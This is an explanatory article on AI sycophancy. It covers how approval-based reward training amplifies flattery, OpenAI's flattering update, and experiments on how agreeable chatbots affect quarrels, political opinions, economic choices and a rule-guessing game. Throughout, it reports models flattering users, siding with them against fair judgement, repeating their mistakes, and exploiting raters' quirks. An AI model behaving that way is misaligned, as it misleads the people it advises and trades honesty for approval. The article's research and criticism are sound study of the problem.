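Raters compare the two, and 55% prefer B. Perhaps B sounds friendlier, or some raters also overlooked the missing rent. The reward model, the program that learns to predict raters' choices, turns this preference into a score for each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers B is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is B's score minus A's. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.2.

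With no other constraint, a language model trained on these scores would learn to give answer B every time, because B scores slightly higher. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the ideal result of training is that the odds of B become e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model gives B 55% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. A weaker penalty amplifies that slight preference, so the model gives B 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05.

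OpenAI's case was more complicated because the company combines several rewards, such as those for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The café example can show how a new reward might upset the balance. We assume that the main reward is 0.3 points higher for the candid answer and the new reward, from thumbs data, is 0.8 points higher for the flattering one, with β at 0.1.

| Weight given to the thumbs data | Combined score favours | How often the model flatters |
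|---|---|---|
| None | Candid answer, by 0.30 | 5% |
| 20% | Candid answer, by 0.08 | 31% |
| 30% | Flattering answer, by 0.03 | 57% |
| 40% | Flattering answer, by 0.14 | 80% |

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights. But they show how a fairly modest adjustment could change a model's character, even though the main reward favours candour as much as before.

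Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from paid raters' comparisons in ways that may favour flattery. The user has just received the praise herself, and she has usually seen only one answer, so she can't compare it with a more candid one. She also clicks long before she finds out whether the café can pay its rent. In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on such short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

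Training on approval can produce other behaviors besides agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit the quirks of the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers. A model could do this by sounding confident or writing at length, if raters like those things.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the incident can't confirm it because several things changed at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the company would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results, and neither account reports such a test. The case for blaming approval therefore rests mainly on research that predates the update.

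### Agreement before and after feedback training

Perez and colleagues (2022), a team led from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were among the first to measure sycophancy in language models. They gave models short biographies of invented users that revealed their views on politics, philosophy or language technology research, then asked a related question. On philosophy and language technology, the largest models chose the answer matching the user's view more than 90% of the time.

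This result suggests that training on approval isn't the only cause of agreement, because models agreed about as often before feedback training as after it. A model trained only to predict text has learned from many conversations between like-minded people, so it may continue a conversation by agreeing. However, Perez and colleagues also found that the reward model scored agreeing answers higher, so feedback training rewarded the models for continuing to agree.

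Sharma and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, studied the preferences themselves. Lee (2026) summarises their findings in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post on why people choose agreeable AI. Both people and reward models more often chose answers that matched the user's opinion. In a noticeable minority of cases, they preferred a persuasively written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training a model to score higher with the reward model sometimes made its answers less accurate. Sharma and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). "In part" seems right, because models agreed with their users before anyone had rated their answers.

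### Do people want an AI that agrees?

Raters usually judge other people's conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) set out to learn what users themselves like. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. One put accuracy before agreement and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth was the default, with no instructions about personality.

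The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, and the researchers recorded how often the model's final answer was right. In another, they gave the model each side's account of the same quarrel and counted how often it told both people they weren't in the wrong.

| Version | Right answers after pressure | Cleared both sides of a quarrel |
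|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 19% |
| Default | 59.6% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 63% |

All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge in which no user expressed an opinion. Their knowledge was about equal, so the differences in the table come from how they responded to people. The default was already fairly sycophantic. On the three question sets Perez and colleagues had used, it agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

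In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each used one of the versions to discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also averaged less than the default for satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

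The study doesn't show that people prefer an AI that gives them wrong answers, because it measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Participants in the discussions never saw a model abandon a correct answer, and a proposal such as a four-day week doesn't have one, so they saw the drawbacks of candour without much of the benefit. The instructions may also have changed both how warm the model sounded and how readily it disagreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If it was the latter, developers could fix much of the problem by training models to disagree more politely.

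People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, whichever version took part. But the accuracy-first version may have limited entrenchment. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of its discussions, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three, although the researchers didn't test this difference for significance. People's confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the default. This evidence is also tentative, because the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

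The second study was a better test of whether candid feedback is useful. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining to a shop about a pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using an AI's comments. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. A model graded the final emails without being shown which version each writer had used, and it rated all four groups about equally. The task was probably too easy, since most adults can write a decent complaint without anyone challenging their assumptions.

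Hall and Hart (2026) chose a subject that people care about more. According to Lee, 438 people each picked a problem in their romantic life or another relationship and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot better, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

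Hall and Hart didn't measure decisions, and people can feel they have learned something without making a better decision. Each person also had only one conversation. Still, two experiments with different subjects both found that the default is already close to the agreeable end, which is in line with the preference Ibrahim and colleagues found when people tried three unlabelled AIs. On these results, a company that wants good ratings gains nothing by making an assistant more agreeable and loses approval by making it more candid.

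### People who notice the flattery

Extra sycophancy brought no gain, which may help explain why users reacted so badly to the April update. Someone can enjoy a supportive answer but tire of getting many of them. People may also object to flattery once they recognise it, and nobody pointed it out to participants in the experiments.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how ChatGPT users discuss sycophancy on Reddit, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating. Some had devised tests for it, such as presenting a deliberately weak business idea, pretending to be somebody else or putting the same question to a rival model. One user, who was relying on ChatGPT to help build a start-up, reported that it backed every bad idea they proposed.

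Others, who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness, sometimes sought out the affirmation and described it as a comfort. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, but that depends on what counts as sycophancy. An AI can comfort a lonely person without telling her that her friends are to blame. Some users complained that ChatGPT did blame friends, encouraging people to withdraw from those who were trying to help.

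These posts can't show how common each attitude is, because the researchers found them by searching for words associated with flattery and agreement. Users' memories of particular versions aren't reliable either. One user praised the April release of GPT-4o for its objectivity and complained that later versions had become too agreeable, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's account.

### What developers now ask of their models

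OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the update. The rule was in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and may "politely push back" when a request goes against the user's interests. The rule had little effect because OpenAI had no test that would have blocked the release of a model that broke it.

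After the incident, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when users like the model and the only evidence is testers' impressions. In August 2025 it reported that, on prompts meant to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a broader set of tests of how well models follow the whole Model Spec.

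A model that flatters less blatantly or scores low on one such test can still be sycophantic in other ways. The default version of GPT-5.4-mini, a later model than GPT-5, still sided with users on most questions of opinion in tests by Naveed and Fain. When users claimed to like a piece of work, the model's feedback was also more positive in 95% of the comparisons where the feedback differed at all.

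The current Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and human agency bear directly on disagreement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and where it is unsure, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that hides the missing rent from the café owner violates both values.

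The new Spec's foundation, faithfulness to human intent, is harder to apply. The café owner may hope for praise, but she also wants a café that makes money. OpenAI asks its models to understand what people value as well as what they literally request, which favours mentioning the rent. A model trained on her clicks could easily learn that she only wanted praise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully meet the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

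Anthropic also trains its models on written principles, which it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, it asks Claude not to flatter people or be sycophantic, and to be tactfully honest even when they won't like the answer. OpenAI asks for something similar, and both companies still face the difficulty of rewarding candour in training when people often prefer agreement.

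Instructions alone can reduce sycophancy considerably. Lee describes a study by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, so the effect on people is unknown. Suppressing sycophancy can also have side effects, including the loss of rational updating that Ma and colleagues describe.

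OpenAI's other remedy is to let people choose among several personalities. Choice would help the Reddit users who are sick of praise, but if most people are like Hall and Hart's participants, they will choose the chatbot that validates them. Lee therefore argues that companies should make restraint the default, at least in counselling and conversations about important decisions. Such conversations are common. In a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month, 44% had consulted it about their mental health or used it for counselling. Of those, 18% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

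## Agreeable AI advice on quarrels, politics and economic choices

Training on approval makes AI models side with their users, which matters most if it changes what people think and do. Three groups of researchers have tested whether it does, and their main findings seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, people were less willing to apologise when an AI took their side in a quarrel than when it didn't. In another, agreeable chatbots made political opinions more extreme. But in an experiment on 30 economic decisions, an AI that mostly argued for what people already wanted to do brought those with opposite inclinations closer together.

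### How much more often AI takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of something the user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which other people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. The researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the writer.
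- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

One Reddit user left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. Readers blamed the user, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a model being 49% more likely than a person to approve. But in the appendix to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models were more than twice as likely to approve. On requests for advice, people approved in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, while the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. If the models had been only 49% more likely to approve, their average would have been about 58%.

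Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reported "twice as likely", which is closer, but applied it to the r/AmITheAsshole posts. No ratio can be calculated for those, because the researchers picked only posts where people had judged against the writer, making the human approval rate 0%. The models approved of 51% of these posts and 47% of the harmful acts, for which the paper gives no human figure. The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is best read as percentage points.

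The rates for requests for advice and harmful acts exclude the majority of replies, which neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The preprint's figures imply that, across all replies to the requests for advice, models explicitly approved 25% of the time and people 12%, while models explicitly disapproved 3% of the time and people 19%. The gap between models and people was therefore at least as large for disapproval as for approval.

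### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four r/AmITheAsshole posts. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply in which an AI told them either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. In the third, people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own.

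The table shows how people who got the agreeing AI differed from those who got the disapproving one.

| | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Own quarrel | 800 | 25% | 10% |

For people's own quarrels, these percentages correspond to about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either judgement. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one.

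The main weakness is that the third experiment compared the agreeing AI only with a disapproving one, which the researchers instructed to regard whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral AI or a group that used no AI, the experiment cannot show whether the agreeing AI made people more self-righteous, the disapproving one made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

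The agreeing AI was at least realistic. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeing AI's than to the disapproving AI's. The experiment therefore compares something like an ordinary assistant with one that always blames its user.

We also can't tell whether people were wrong to think they were in the right in their own quarrels. The researchers asked for ambiguous cases, such as going to a former partner's art show without telling the current one, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because readers with no stake in them had blamed the writer.

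Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral AI. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right or refusing to apologise, so this result doesn't contradict what Cheng and colleagues found. But it suggests that much of the difference in their study came from the disapproval.

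The disapproving AI may also have helped by raising the other person's point of view, which it did much more often than the agreeing AI. The agreeing AI did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. An AI could describe the other side of a quarrel without condemning its user, but these experiments didn't test one like that.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly gave them a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one instructed to challenge them, or one with no special instructions.

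Brief conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The higher self-ratings are the easiest effect to call a mistake, since a short chat about politics can't have made anyone more intelligent, but a more extreme opinion about guns may be better or worse than the one it replaced.

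The disagreeing chatbots made people's opinions less extreme and less certain, but people enjoyed them less and mostly chose the agreeing ones. They considered the disagreeing chatbots highly biased and the agreeing ones unbiased, although the researchers had told both kinds of chatbot which side to take. People who judge an AI's fairness by how it feels to talk to it would therefore tend to trust an AI that entrenches their views.

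Particle's news summary, *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, states that the disagreeing chatbots did not make opinions less extreme, which contradicts the preprint's abstract. The abstract is the better authority, though the effect may not have appeared in every test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that chatbots told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted opinions in these experiments and that the standard models had no effect.

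One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the validation but left the facts one-sided would therefore get a less popular chatbot that still entrenched opinions. A warm chatbot that presented facts from both sides might avoid both problems.

Another experiment found that people can be influenced by a chatbot they don't much like. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to one of three chatbots before discussing a topic online with someone else. The chatbot that opposed participants' views shifted their opinions the most, even though they trusted it less than the others and thought it communicated worse. Participants whose chatbot reinforced their views expressed more agreement with the next person they talked to. The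 experiments on quarrels would suggest a less sociable result, although agreeable wording doesn't show that anyone had become more open-minded.

### Thirty economic choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a group that made decisions without AI, which shows what people would have done if they hadn't consulted it. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, working out a tax bill, and deciding how much money to give a stranger. Most tasks involved real payments.

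For each task, participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or after about three minutes with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic one. Both AIs used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The only difference was that the sycophantic AI had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

In one task, three strangers each had $3 and could put some of it into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.2 and split it equally, so each dollar returned only 40 cents to the person who contributed it but raised the group's total. When one participant leaned towards contributing little, the ordinary AI sympathised, suggested a middle course and worked out the payoffs. That participant contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic AI praised the instincts of another participant with the same leaning, who contributed nothing. Two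 people prove little, but they illustrate how an AI can sound agreeable and still mention something that changes a decision.

The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. The table shows the average gap, in standard deviations, between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
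| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary AI narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic AI left it almost unchanged, so sycophancy weakened the benefit but didn't drive people further apart than if they had decided alone. The ordinary AI narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was often too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest sign of a widening gap was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and even that was marginal (p = 0.054).

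Moving closer together is not necessarily an improvement, because two people with different tastes should make different choices. The better evidence that the AI helped comes from the tasks with correct answers, where it reduced people's errors by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident in their exact choices, but not significantly more confident that the side they had first leaned towards was right.

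Part of the narrowing may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, and more random choices between two options tend to pull the averages of opposed groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's certainty rather than their choices in those tasks, the overall narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Randomness can't explain the whole result, because people also became more accurate, which randomness would not cause.

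The result surprised most experts. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the AI would be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected it to widen the gap, and only 10% expected it to narrow the gap by as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about sycophancy just before asking for predictions about the gap, which may have made respondents more pessimistic.

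### How people can learn from slanted advice

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect an AI to favor their views, so they can discount the slant and keep the information, as they might with a friend who is always encouraging.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to invest in shares. One is inclined to invest $800 and the other $200, so they are $600 apart. The AI's honest estimate is $500, but the AI shifts its advice towards the amount each person favours. Each person then settles halfway between her first idea and what she believes is the AI's honest estimate.

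| Slant in the AI's advice | Advice to the two people | Final gap if they believe the advice | Final gap if they expect a slant of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $600 and $400 | $400 | $300 |
| $300 | $800 and $200 | $600 | $500 |
| $500 | $1,000 and $0 | $800 | $700 |

In Conlon and Schwardmann's mathematical model, the amount of sycophancy makes no difference on average once users know how much to expect. If the slant is $100 and a user expects it, she subtracts it and recovers the honest estimate. If the slant is larger than she expects, she subtracts too little and learns less. If people came to expect a slant of $300, they would subtract all of it, and the gap would be $300 again. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by contrast, a careful reasoner goes wrong because she mistakes evidence chosen to suit her for a fair sample.

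These invented figures also show that the gap can narrow even if people don't discount the slant. People who believe the mildly slanted advice still end up closer together, because the advice is more moderate than their own plans. So the narrowing alone doesn't show that people in the experiment discounted the slant.

Two other results fit the explanation better. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, who presumably know better how agreeable it is. It narrowed less with the more sycophantic AI, which was more one-sided than participants would have been used to. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

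The evidence more strongly supports the idea that people were responding to information. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. The length of the conversation and the number of questions the AI asked made no clear difference. The balance of arguments also predicted convergence better than agreement or flattery did. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, made opinions more extreme. The convergence patterns are all correlations within the experiment.

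### Are companies and users pushing for more agreement?

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used two models, so it could have missed a trend towards more sycophantic ones. To check, they sent their 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary AI, and none was as one-sided as its more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

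Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic AI to the ordinary one either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though these differences are tiny.

By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the agreeing AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. But Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared strong agreement with the ordinary amount. People may like an AI to agree with them up to a point that current models have already reached. Naveed and Fain's experiments also suggested this, since their sycophantic versions were no more popular than the default.

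Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, and that regulators could require developers to test for it before releasing a model. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces aren't making sycophancy worse. Both can be right, because sycophancy can stay steady at a level that is too high.

Consulting AI on the wrong subjects might still harm people. Participants in the economic experiment were keener to have its help with complex tasks and those with correct answers than with moral or strategic ones. But outside the laboratory, many people ask AI about personal matters. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

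### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared the agreeable AI with different things. In the economic experiment, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic AI than with the ordinary one. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the group without AI, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart, a conclusion similar to those of the other two sets of experiments.

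| | Agreeable AI compared with | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that disapproves | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | More self-righteous, less willing |
| Rathje and colleagues | AI that disagrees, AI without special instructions | Extremity and certainty of political opinions | More extreme and more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary AI | No AI | Economic choices | Closer together |
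| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic AI | Ordinary AI | Economic choices | Further apart |

All three sets of experiments give developers reason to make models less agreeable. But none of them shows that an ordinary AI makes people more extreme than they would have been without AI, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to consult one.

What the studies measured also matters. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues mostly asked people how they felt or what they believed, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices. In the economic experiment, people who talked to the ordinary AI were more confident in their decisions afterward, even though they had, on average, moved away from their first leaning. Researchers who measured only confidence might have mistaken this for entrenchment.

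The subject probably matters too, although the evidence is weaker. An AI can supply arithmetic that a person calculating a tax bill may need, but it has less information about a quarrel than the person describing it and gets only one side. The one-sided account can't fully excuse the AI, because readers on r/AmITheAsshole also got only one side and still noticed from the post what the writer had done wrong, which the models often failed to point out.

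Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others. But their moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers, so people could change their minds without losing much pride. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, as in politics or conflicts between groups. The Financial Times' data editor argues, Semafor reports, that AI tends to move people towards mainstream and expert opinion. That fits the economic results, but it offers little guidance about a quarrel between sisters, because there is no expert opinion on it.

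Researchers could settle more of this by randomly assigning people in a real quarrel to use an ordinary AI, a neutral AI or no AI. They would also need the other person's account of the quarrel, so that independent judges could decide who owed whom an apology.

### Three weeks of agreement

One conversation may also be too short to show the most important effects. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about doubtful plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

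Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their AI and to the people close to them. They still favored those people over the sycophantic AI, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than they favored them over the neutral one. Feeling understood seemed to explain much of this difference, but greater certainty did not.

The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had planned this only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. They suggest that the AI made people's friends seem less understanding by comparison.

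Choosing candour may have drawbacks. People felt less understood by the challenging AI than by the sycophantic one, found it less helpful and were less inclined to act on its advice. They were also less certain, which may be a benefit when they plan to neglect sleep. Over the three weeks, however, the sycophantic AI did not improve people's emotional well-being any more than the challenging or neutral one did, so the pleasure of being agreed with seems not to have lasted beyond the conversations.

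Agreement from an AI may also discourage people from seeking a second opinion. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with an AI and then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After a sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). They could still matter in a quarrel, because a friend may know the other person and have heard their side.

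### Advice that repeats the user's mistakes

An AI can also mislead people by building on what they have already written, even if it doesn't praise them or take their side. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little experience of chatbots rank items by their importance in imaginary survival situations. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared each ranking's top six items with those chosen by experts, using a score that gives more weight to the items placed highest.

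On average, 2.2 of a participant's first six items were not among the experts' choices. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's recommendations. People who began with worse rankings therefore tended to get worse advice, although they needed good advice most. The more of a user's mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the less accurate their final ranking was.

This pattern in GPT-4o's answers may have a cause other than sycophancy. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model may repeat items just because they appear in the conversation. People and models may also tend to choose some of the same wrong items independently. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model for its ranking before showing it the user's. Whatever the cause, a user who sees her own mistake repeated in the AI's answer may take the repetition as independent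 confirmation.

The finding is compatible with the gain in accuracy in the economic experiment, because an AI can help people on average while giving its worst advice to those who start out most mistaken. The ranking study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone.

Koyuturk and colleagues tested whether training users would help. Everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. About half then learned general tips for writing clear requests, while the others learned to leave out their assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. The second kind of training didn't reduce the share of users' mistakes that GPT-4o repeated, or make final rankings more accurate. It did cut the odds of GPT-4o putting a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, by about three-quarters relative to the general training. However, GPT-4o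 had copied that group's rankings more closely to begin with, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

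## A rule-guessing game: how an agreeing AI misleads a careful reasoner

An AI that repeats a user's mistakes back to her can mislead her even if she reasons perfectly, if she doesn't know how it chose what to show her. She isn't necessarily to blame, then, for not noticing. A guessing game from 1960 illustrates this well because we can calculate exactly how strongly each piece of evidence in it supports a guess.

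### Wason's hidden rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students made up more sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers increase.

Six students announced the correct rule in their first announcement. Most of the others gave a narrower rule, typically that the numbers go up by two. They had mainly tried sets that went up by two, which all fitted the correct rule because their numbers increased. Students whose first announcement was right had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong.

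Some tests that look demanding are useless. A student who believes the rule is "up by two" and tries 6-4-2 will hear that it doesn't fit, which is what she would expect if she were right. She can refute her rule only with a set that breaks it but fits the hidden one, such as 1-50-99. Even a refutation didn't always help. One student announced that the numbers must rise in regular steps, learned this was wrong, and immediately announced the same rule in different words.

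Trying examples that fit one's guess can reveal an error when the guess is too broad, as Cowley and Byrne (2005) explain in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*. If the hidden rule is "even numbers rising by two", someone who guesses "rising by two" can try 3-5-7 and discover the mistake. The method fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's game. Cowley and Byrne also found that people refuted a poor guess more readily when it belonged to an imaginary player than when it was their own. A partner who looks for the counterexamples we neglect could therefore be useful, provided the partner doesn't just adopt our guess.

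### An AI that picks the examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, published in February 2026, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths changed the game so that an AI supplied the examples. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Each of 557 people saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of three numbers, and they guessed and rated again. They made their final guess after GPT-5.1 showed them a second and last set.

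The researchers gave the AI one of five sets of instructions. The confirming AI chose number triples that fitted both the person's guess and the hidden rule, such as 8-10-12 for somebody who had guessed "increases by 2". The disconfirming AI chose triples that fitted the hidden rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third version ignored the guess and used a prepared list of random even numbers. The agreeable AI praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and the default AI was told only to run the game.

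| AI's behaviour | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even sets | 29.5% (28 of 95) |
| Disconfirming sets | 14.1% (14 of 99) |
| Agreeable | 11.8% (12 of 102) |
| Confirming sets | 8.4% (9 of 107) |
| Default | 5.9% (6 of 101) |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default AI, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). The other differences are less certain. People who used the default AI did worse than those who used the disconfirming one, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The gap between confirming and disconfirming sets could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths call the default and confirming versions statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference under 11.9 points, twice the default group's discovery rate, as equivalent.

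The results for confidence are clearer. Between the first and last guesses, confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sets and 5.4 points with the default AI. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sets and 56.8 points with random ones. People with the default AI became slightly more confident even though 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random sets lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since seven in ten of them hadn't found the rule either.

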